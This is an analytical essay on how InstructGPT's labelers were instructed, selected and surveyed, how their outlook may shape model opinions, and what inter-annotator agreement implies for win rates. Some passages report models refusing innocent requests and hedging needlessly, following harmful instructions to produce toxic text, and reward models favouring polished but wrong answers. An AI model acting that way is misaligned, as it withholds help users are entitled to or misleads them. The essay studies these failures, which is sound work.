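InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, which the researchers call perhaps its greatest limitation. When they prompted it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One would expect this from training data in which labelers put helpfulness first.

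Another habit seems to come from a more specific instruction. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly obvious answer. The researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT began by claiming that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and its distance from the pumpkin. Only then did it suggest that the pumpkin might break. (GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.)

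Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means being open about what one doesn't know. A labeler may be right to prefer a cautious answer when the question is uncertain. But the reward model is trained on the labelers' rankings without their reasons, so it may learn to score cautious phrases highly whatever the question. Reinforcement learning would then make those phrases more common, even in answers to simple questions. This account is plausible, but the researchers don't describe an experiment in which they removed the instruction to test it.

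The published excerpts from the evaluation instructions don't mention epistemic humility, and the example about Hillary Clinton discourages hedging. InstructGPT hedged when the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, responding that there was no clear answer and offering several theories. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. Labelers who followed the final instructions should have marked such answers down, so the evaluation could penalize habits that the training had created.

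OpenAI had similar problems with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), underspecified instructions to labelers can lead to unwanted behavior after RLHF, such as giving advice on committing crimes, refusing innocent requests, or hedging too much. OpenAI responded by writing more detailed rules and having GPT-4, rather than people, apply them. GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each output as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI then used these classifications as an additional reward during training.

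An early version of GPT-4 refused to help a user find cheap cigarettes. A later version warned that smoking is harmful and then suggested several places to buy cheap cigarettes. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including extra training prompts about safety, so the rubric may not be the only reason for the difference.

### The question about potential harm

Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers also answered a yes/no question about whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped it because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. A toxic sentence could hurt someone who reads it in a live chatbot but be useful for training a filter that detects toxic language. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers try out its models, and labelers could not see how a customer planned to use an output.

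The researchers instead relied on narrower yes/no questions, such as whether the output contained violent content. Labelers can answer most of these from the text alone, but the answers are less informative about harm, since a harmless crime story can also contain violence.

The ranking instructions still required some speculation. Labelers had to estimate which of two flawed outputs was more likely to harm an end user, and to apply the high-stakes rule, they had to guess how serious the user's situation was. They could avoid comparing harms by ranking the outputs as tied, but they still had to judge the stakes.

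### Simpler instructions

Other developers have given labelers much less guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

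With this design, workers never received a rule for trading helpfulness against harmlessness. The researchers set the balance afterwards by mixing the two sets of data. The mixture mattered because reward models trained mainly on one set performed much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained to favor helpful responses usually chose the wrong response when the aim was to avoid harm. Many of the harmlessness conversations were deliberate attempts to get harmful responses, so the two aims conflicted far more often in them than in ordinary requests to InstructGPT.

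Bai and colleagues hoped that a variety of opinions would make up for the lack of detailed rules, and to some extent it did. Their reward model picked the better response 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75%. But the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

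The reward models similarly overrated answers that looked good. In one test, they scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both responses, whereas the reward models had been trained only on text generated by other models, so this example may exaggerate the problem.

OpenAI instructed labelers evaluating GPT-4 to judge whether a response was what the user would have wanted, given the prompt. The labelers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the API. They saw one response from each model, in random order and without the models' names, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts.

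The GPT-4 technical report's footnote on its comparison with GPT-3.5 mentions no priority among helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeler who thinks most people want the truth will still reward accuracy, but one who thinks the user wanted a confident answer may not. OpenAI had removed prompts with sexual content, hate speech and other sensitive material, so labelers seldom had to choose between satisfying a user and avoiding harm. GPT-4's 70.2% win rate over GPT-3.5 can't be compared with InstructGPT's 85% over GPT-3, because the opponents, prompts and instructions were all different.

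Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) departed furthest from a shared rubric in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For their Community Alignment dataset, collected in 2025 from people in five countries, they asked annotators to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests, and to disregard what the company or anyone else might value. These instructions appeared under the heading "Personal Opinion Only".

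| Evaluation or dataset | What people judged | How it dealt with conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, with examples | A written priority and exceptions |
| Bai and colleagues | The more helpful and honest response, or in other sessions the more harmful one | Separate tasks, which the researchers combined later |
| GPT-4 comparison | What the user would have wanted | The labeler's view of the user, after OpenAI had removed sensitive prompts |
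| Community Alignment | Their own preference | Each annotator's own values |

The personal-opinion instruction suited Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to learn how people's preferences differ, but it would be a poor way to test whether a model follows someone else's instructions. An annotator who dislikes poetry could honestly rank a refusal above the sonnet the user requested. OpenAI's labelers were supposed to put the user's wishes before their own, although the customer-assistant test also relied on their own preferences.

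### How much the wording matters

Changing one question can move a win rate by several points, at least when the judge is a language model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 judge summaries under two sets of instructions. One asked which summary better covered the important information in a post. The other also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 tended to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The extra question raised the win rate of the strongest method they compared from a narrow loss at 47% to a narrow win at 54%. Human raters put it at 58%. The weakest method's win rate barely changed, from 13% to 12%.

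People seem to ignore some changes of wording that affect language models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people ten versions of the instructions for each of two tasks: rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Ten people labeled each text under each version. Typos and a reversed list of answer options affected people less than language models. People and models were both sensitive to changes in the answer options, such as synonyms for the labels or a different format for the scale.

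These were classification tasks, and the researchers chose many of the versions based on how much those versions had changed the language models' answers. The results therefore don't predict how much a given change would have shifted InstructGPT's win rates, but they suggest that minor rephrasing would have mattered less than changes to the choices labelers faced. Reversing the priority between helpfulness and truthfulness is a bigger change than either, because it changes what counts as the better output.

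More detailed rules can also make one team's ratings consistent without bringing them closer to another team's. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested this with six pairs of researchers, each pair acting as a separate research group. The pairs rated chatbot responses for appropriateness, the amount of information and how human they seemed. All the pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions, and each developed its own guidelines.

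Two of the pairs followed the full procedure, which the researchers call LEAP. Each person rated 50 responses alone, then discussed the disagreements with their partner for up to 30 minutes and rated the same responses again. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7. Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The pairs then moved on to 50 new responses. Agreement dropped at first, because the new responses involved questions the partners hadn't discussed, but both pairs got back to 0.7 on the second attempt.

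People agreed more with their own partner than with members of the other pair, on all three qualities and in both rounds. The gap was smaller for appropriateness, which people may understand in similar ways without discussing it. The remaining four pairs discussed their disagreements but rated new responses each time. None of them reached an agreement of 0.7, and their guidelines also diverged.

The experiment was small, and agreement is easy to raise by having people discuss responses and then rate the same ones again. Lee and colleagues still give a good reason not to treat consistency within a team as proof that the team is measuring the right thing. OpenAI's labelers also shared one set of guidelines and asked the same researchers about difficult cases in a chat room. Labelers at another company could have followed a different rule about invented quantities just as consistently and chosen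 the other shopping list.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own preferences influenced the model because they wrote the instructions and answered the labelers' questions. They call for more research on how different instructions and rating forms affect the data and the resulting model.

### Why detailed instructions are still useful

Without written rules, each labeler has to decide alone how much a factual error matters or whether a refusal counts as helpful. These preferences still affect the data, but nobody reading the results can tell what they were.

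Disagreement over labeling criteria can ruin a dataset. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of human judgements about the safety of model responses, used 70 full-time crowdworkers with experience of labeling text. In an earlier attempt, the researchers and the annotation team disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer could count as harmless, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalization of marijuana. A large part of the rankings became unusable, and the researchers concluded that their criteria for harm had been too simple.

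For comparing models, a detailed rubric therefore seems better than none, if the researchers publish it. Readers can then see, for example, that under the rubric a short, accurate answer about an eviction should beat a fuller one with a small error, and decide whether they agree. The InstructGPT paper lets readers do this for the final evaluation, but it only briefly describes the helpfulness-first rule that labelers followed during training, even though that rule did more to shape the model.

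## Who the labelers were and whose judgement they supplied

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 labelers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Labelers on the earlier projects had mostly judged summaries, whereas InstructGPT's labelers would read whatever customers typed, including some controversial requests. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognizing harmful outputs. They tested candidates in four ways:

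- Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and outputs, and the researchers compared the flags with their own. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for prompts from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced response. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
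- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags, 75% on the rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective. The fourth test had no cutoff. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used this test to build a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content about many groups. A candidate's confidence is weak evidence of that ability, since people who know little about a group may not notice what they miss.

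New labelers went through an onboarding process before they started, and could take difficult cases to the researchers' chat room throughout the project.

### The labelers' backgrounds

Information about the labelers' backgrounds comes from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These percentages are consistent with 18 answers, so they represent four, four and three people. The other seven each had a different nationality, including Albanian and Zimbabwean. Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree, and seven of those had a master's.

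Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, that is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. Ten of the 19 respondents gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian", and these may include Bangladeshis, since the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category.

More than half of the labelers' nationalities are unknown. If there were exactly 40 labelers, the Filipino share could be anywhere from 10% (if only the four who reported being Filipino were) to 65% (if everyone who didn't answer was too). The true share is probably much closer to the 22% found among respondents than to either extreme, but people who answer a voluntary survey can differ from those who ignore it. The survey counts people rather than judgements, so it can't show whose rankings dominated the data. The published results also don't cover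 income, religion or politics, which makes later claims about the labelers' outlook hard to test.

### How the researchers shaped the labels

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because they wanted close communication with contractors who did the work full-time. This is reasonable when the rules are complicated and still changing, because a researcher can explain a new rule to 40 people in an afternoon and find out who has misunderstood it. That would be much harder with thousands of occasional workers.

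The same closeness gave the researchers a lot of influence over the answers, because every labeler who read a ruling in the chat room would tend to follow it. Screening for agreement has a similar effect before the work begins. Suppose half of the candidates share the researchers' ranking on 80% of comparisons and half on 70%, and each candidate ranks 50 pairs. With a strict 75% cutoff, about 81% of the first group would pass but only 22% of the second. The first group would make up 79% of the people hired, although it was only half of the applicants and its tastes were only slightly closer to the researchers'. (Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the test contained, and their cutoff was soft.)

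Candidates can score low on such a test because they are careless and, for example, don't notice that an output ignored the question, or because they read carefully but have different values from the researchers. A cutoff removes both groups. With ordinary requests it probably removes mostly careless people, but with political or religious text it is more likely to remove people who see the subject differently. The remaining labelers were therefore partly stand-ins for the researchers, but imperfect ones, since a candidate could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the rankings and still be hired.

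Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflects the preferences of OpenAI's customers, as well as those of the labelers and the researchers. Customers supply the prompts, so the model learns to do what they find valuable, and sometimes what their own users find valuable. These can conflict. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people online for as long as possible, while its users would rather get an answer and leave. The researchers add that OpenAI's customers were an unrepresentative group.

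The InstructGPT researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they doubt that one model could satisfy everybody. They suggest that developers might train models that can adapt to different groups. They also suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority when a text mainly affects that minority. InstructGPT's training used neither approach.

### Extensions, evidence or authorities

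Whether this much influence is a flaw depends on the role the labelers were meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles.

A labeler who acts as an extension of the designers tries to give the answer the designers would give if they had the time. The designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong.

A labeler who provides evidence tells the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are likely to make mistakes.

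Labelers with authority help decide how the model should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree, because the labelers are a fair sample of the public. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and thinks it probably has this authority only if the designers have consented to it.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting data.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
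|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between labelers | A single answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between labelers | A single answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement with the designers or with each other | Keep the shares of opinion |
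| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement with the designers or with each other | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Agreement between labelers is a bad test for the last two roles because people within a community disagree. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, a good sample of labelers should split the same way.

InstructGPT's design fits the extension role best. The researchers used their own labels as the standard and selected labelers who agreed with them. They collected only one labeler's judgement for most comparisons. That is acceptable if every labeler is trying to reproduce the same view, but a single judgement can't show how a community is divided. Coyne also classifies InstructGPT as extension, citing the agreement cutoffs and the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He puts OpenAI's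 two earlier summarization projects in the same category.

He classifies the Anthropic project of Bai and colleagues as an example of evidence. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few who did very poor work. His examples of authority include jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts how each labeler would vote and lets a developer decide which groups sit on the "jury".

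Coyne argues that InstructGPT's design has two smaller inconsistencies: the flagging test and the question about cultural groups both treat labelers as sources of evidence, unlike the rest of the screening. This is convincing for the question, because it relies on candidates having knowledge that the researchers may lack. It is less convincing for the flagging test, because the researchers scored answers against their own labels, as they would if they wanted labelers who reproduced their own judgement.

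His other criticism is that labelers had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without being told whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. The written definitions and priorities in the instructions narrow the choice, but in borderline cases labelers pick the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which leaves room for personal taste.

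The researchers' interest in user intent complicates the classification. Coyne allows that designers may want labelers to track something other than the designers' opinions, and argues that they should then choose people who are good at tracking it. OpenAI's researchers had such a goal, since they asked labelers to work out what each customer meant. But they screened candidates by comparing their judgements with those of researchers who had only the text of the prompt to go on. A candidate who understood a Brazilian teacher's request better than the researchers did would therefore have scored lower for disagreeing with them.

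If the labelers were extensions of the researchers, the 85% win rate over GPT-3 estimates how often OpenAI's researchers would have preferred InstructGPT under their own rules. It is then no objection that the labelers were unrepresentative, as Coyne points out, but it becomes a serious one when someone cites the 85% as evidence of what customers or the public want. The labelers also can't count as representatives of the public, because their authority would depend on their independence, and selecting them for agreement with the designers removed it.

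Coyne recommends choosing the labelers' role to suit the question. Designers can reasonably decide the tone of their own product, but they should ask knowledgeable people about facts and ask a community what offends it. For political controversies, such as whether a model should refuse to discuss a disputed election, he favors the authority role. He would therefore collect separate data for each kind of question. InstructGPT's labelers combined tone, accuracy, offensiveness and politics in one overall ranking.

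### Whether the labelers' outlook shows in the model

The best-known evidence comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, on subjects such as guns, religion and automation. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of similarity is

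alignment = average over all questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of answer options, and W is how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the group's answers. If everyone in a group chooses the first of four options and the model puts all its probability on the second, W is 1 and the alignment on that question is 0.67. If the model puts it all on the fourth, W is 3 and the alignment is 0.

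The table compares a base model, trained only on internet text, with one that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

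The base model was closest to poorer people and moderates, and the trained model to richer people and liberals. These differences between groups are small compared with the trained model's drop in similarity to every group. The drop is partly because the trained model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while even groups with a strong majority view contain people who disagree.

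Santurkar and colleagues write that the groups closest to OpenAI's trained models "line up" with the labelers in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warn that this match can't identify the labelers behind these models, because OpenAI had not published the data or described the workforce for its commercial systems.

The InstructGPT survey also has no figures on income or politics, so nobody can check whether its labelers were rich or liberal. At least 15 of the 18 labelers who gave a nationality were not American, so they belonged to none of the groups in the polls. Santurkar and colleagues link the models' poor match with people over 65 to the lack of labelers that age, but the base models, which had no labelers, matched older people poorly too. AI21's model with human feedback stayed close to the base models' pattern, so feedback doesn't always produce this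 shift.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found almost the opposite pattern in seven public reward models. The study adapted the same method, treating a higher score for an answer as a stronger opinion. The models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education. The models tended to rank the demographic groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, although they agreed less about education (0.42). The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because these models were trained on different datasets from OpenAI's, but it makes it unlikely that training on preferences always pushes a model towards the views of educated liberals.

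### Other sources of a model's opinions

Some of a model's opinions come from the text it is trained on before any labeler is involved. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios between 1.7 to 1 and 2.6 to 1 in the original training text. In the one family with public data for the later stages, the ratio rose to 6.3 to 1 in the demonstrations and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. That family's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions on eight policy issues. The models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data (0.88 on average), but Ceron and colleagues didn't test whether changing the data would change the positions.

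A reward model can also keep values from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference between the two families was hard to remove. InstructGPT's reward model started as a version of GPT-3, so its scores may also have reflected values that no labeler chose.

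Labelers may have more influence through the demonstrations they write than through the outputs they rank. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions of Llama and Qwen models during training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning on example answers changed these positions early and sometimes by a lot. One dataset made a small Llama model's answers on immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, while another made them 15 points more supportive.

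Further training on a standard preference dataset usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. But with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used, support on the topic of climate change rose by 20 points. Preference training could also change the model's positions when Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose paired answers clearly differed in values. InstructGPT's labelers supplied data for both stages of training, so they could have influenced its opinions at both.

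The most direct test is to train the same model on different people's ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants, and repeated this with seven base models. They then used a language model to score the results.

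Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback was similar. Models trained on women's feedback were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. The effects were limited to the quality participants rated, so training on women's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change emotional awareness.

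This is good evidence that the outlook of a pool of labelers can affect a model, at least on prompts chosen to bring out such differences. But some of the researchers' technical choices had larger effects. Training on every rating, instead of on the majority view of each response, lowered toxicity by a further 8 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback.

### Why outlook may matter little for the win rates

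Most people who sent prompts to OpenAI wanted ordinary help, such as a story, a rewritten paragraph or a list of ideas. In the InstructGPT test set, 11.2% of prompts asked for opinionated content, 3.9% for advice and 0.8% for a moral judgement. Together these make up at most about 16% of prompts, since some may belong to more than one category. If labelers with a very different outlook had lowered InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 by 20 percentage points on all of these prompts and left it unchanged on the rest, the overall figure would have fallen by about 3 points, from 85% to 82%.

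Labelers' judgements are probably also more reliable on ordinary tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people usually have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. On questions such as political neutrality or emotional support, they may make up a preference, because survey respondents often answer to be cooperative even when they have no real opinion. Many of the comparisons with GPT-3 were clear-cut, like the one between the shopping list and the baking instruction.

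Ali and colleagues found some support for this too. Their participants' ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly by gender, politics or ethnicity, but people in their fifties found the responses markedly less helpful than the youngest adults did. Since about three quarters of InstructGPT's surveyed labelers were under 35, the win rates may favor the kind of help that younger people like. The labelers' backgrounds could matter more in the comparison with the supervised baseline, where the choice depended more on tone, length or caution.

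Labelers' views can greatly affect what some users read while barely affecting the win rate. For example, if those views had changed InstructGPT's answers only on moral questions, the overall win rates would hardly have moved.

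## How often labelers agree, and what disagreement does to a win rate

InstructGPT's training labelers, who produced the training data and did the main evaluations, agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. Held-out labelers, who produced no training data, agreed with each other on 77.3 ± 1.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" for such a complex task, and note that OpenAI's own researchers agreed 73 ± 4% of the time in the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. Elsewhere they cite the training labelers' rate, rounded to 73%, to show that labelers disagree on many examples. Both descriptions are fair, because the training labelers agreed about as often as researchers did on a narrower task but still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

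Most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so the agreement rates must come from a smaller set that at least two people judged. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how they chose this set or how they counted ties. A margin of ± 1.5% suggests about 3,400 independent comparisons, but a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so fewer than 100 prompts could have supplied that many comparisons.

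### Correcting for chance

Two labelers who toss coins will agree half the time, so 72.6% is less impressive than it looks. Kappa rescales agreement to allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.45 for the training labelers and 0.55 for the held-out labelers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

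Assuming 50% chance agreement is reasonable if labelers always choose a winner and don't favor one position on the screen. If they can also call ties, chance agreement is lower. Suppose two labelers each call a tie on 20% of pairs and choose each side on 40%. They would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 36% of pairs, and the same 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.57.

### If disagreement is random error

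The simplest model of disagreement assumes that one output in every pair is truly better. Each labeler finds it with probability q, independently of other labelers and regardless of how close the pair is. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% gives q ≈ 0.84, where q is the probability that a labeler is right. This is higher than the agreement rate because two labelers disagree whenever only one of them is wrong.

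These mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. If InstructGPT's output is truly better on a share w of prompts, labelers will prefer it at the rate

observed win rate = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) ≈ 0.164 + 0.672w

Because the better model should win most comparisons, labeler mistakes take away more of its wins than they add, which lowers its measured win rate. Adding more prompts would narrow the error bars but wouldn't remove this effect. Solving the formula for w gives the true win rates for 175B InstructGPT, if the formula describes labeler mistakes correctly.

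| Opponent | Observed win rate | Implied true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% | 81% |
| Supervised baseline | 73.4% | 85% |
| FLAN | 78% | 92% |
| T0 | 79% | 93% |
| GPT-3 | 85% | 102% |

The last figure is impossible, because with q at 0.84 even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 84% of comparisons. Sampling error could explain the excess, since an observed rate of 82%, the bottom of the published interval, implies a true rate of 98%. But even that rate would mean GPT-3 gave the better answer to only one prompt in 50.

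A more natural explanation is that labelers made fewer mistakes in this comparison because many of its pairs were as clear-cut as the zucchini example. They probably disagree more often on closer pairs, such as two competent shopping lists, but uniform noise means the same error rate for every pair.

### How agreement depends on the pairs

The formula behind InstructGPT's reward model describes both close and clear-cut pairs better, because in it the chance that a labeler chooses the better output depends on the gap in quality. If two labelers choose independently, their agreement rises with the gap as follows.

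| Gap in score | Chance that one labeler picks the better output | Chance that two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

An overall rate of 72.6% could come from many mixtures of these. The mixture in OpenAI's data is unknown, but most of the comparisons collected for training were between outputs of supervised models, with some from reinforcement-learning models. If the agreement rate was measured on such comparisons, the pairs were more closely matched than those in the comparison with GPT-3.

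Agreement also depends on how strongly labelers favor one model. Suppose two labelers each prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, and their choices are independent. They will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs because both usually choose the same model. Kappa is then 0.49 if chance agreement is set at 50%, but zero if chance agreement is calculated from how often each labeler chooses InstructGPT. The first figure is more sensible here because labelers who don't know which model wrote which output can't favor InstructGPT 85% of the time by guessing.

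If labelers are interchangeable and judge independently, 74.5% is also the lowest agreement rate consistent with an 85% win rate. Agreement is higher if some prompts are clearer than others, and could reach 100%. For a win rate of 73.4%, agreement could be anywhere from 61% to 100%. A pooled agreement rate therefore can't confirm a particular win rate. But before allowing for sampling error, the 85% win rate implies that labelers' agreement rate when comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 was higher than the pooled 72.6%.

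Using a separate error rate for each kind of pair doesn't fix the correction. Suppose a quarter of the pairs were easy, with 95% agreement, and the rest were close, with 65%. The average would be about 72.5%. If all the comparisons with GPT-3 were easy, the observed 85% win rate would become 87%. If all those with the supervised baseline were close, 73.4% would become 93%. InstructGPT would then beat the supervised baseline more often than it beat GPT-3, although labelers clearly preferred the baseline to GPT-3. The calculation fails because it assumes that even the closest pair has a right answer that labelers often miss.

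### Agreement among experts

Later evaluations with better-qualified judges and more capable models have produced similar agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Raw agreement was 71.4%, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428, close to the 0.45 estimated for InstructGPT's training labelers.

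These pairs were deliberately difficult, because people and a language model had first removed reports with obvious factual errors or poor reasoning and kept only the two best for each question. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and lowest on the arts (0.348). With chance agreement at 50%, those kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 67%.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these labels could predict them. If disagreement is random error, this limit is too low, because agreement between two experts is reduced by both experts' mistakes. Under the uniform-noise model, each expert would be right about 83% of the time and a majority of three about 92%, so a perfect predictor would match about 92% of the majority labels.

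OpenAI found similar agreement when it tested models on professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which. The experts agreed only 70.8% of the time, even though each comparison took more than an hour on average.

This figure isn't strictly comparable with InstructGPT's, because Patwardhan and colleagues gave full credit when two experts reached the same verdict and half credit when only one called a tie. Two people choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score about 56% on this measure, rather than 50%. The study offers direct evidence that agreement depends on which pairs are compared, since agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the professional's.

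### Error or difference of opinion

Experts who still disagree after spending an hour on a comparison may want different things. Suppose InstructGPT writes longer answers than the supervised baseline, and 73% of people prefer longer answers while 27% prefer shorter ones. If nobody makes a mistake and each person would choose the same way again, the win rate is the share of people who prefer InstructGPT's answers. Correcting it from 73% to 85% would wrongly count the minority's preferences as errors.

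If disagreement is random error, the observed 73.4% understates how often InstructGPT gave the better answer. If it comes from stable differences in what labelers prefer, no answer is better for everyone, and 73.4% is the average share of labelers who preferred InstructGPT's. Either way, a labeler drawn at random from this group would prefer InstructGPT's answer about 73% of the time, so that is the safest way to describe the result.

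In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that kept every annotator's answer. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each response a score from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted into preferences for about 12,000 pairs. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference.

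The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more disagreements from each. One disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages for the main causes add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
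| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to list things to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Another user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and the model understood the request differently in its two responses. In one it described itself as a reliable server, and in the other it imitated a command prompt.

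Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, with more than 75% influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Their examples are convincing, but they inferred the causes from the texts and did not test whether annotators would make the same choices again. A disagreement attributed to length could therefore come from two annotators with stable preferences, or from two undecided annotators who happened to notice the length.

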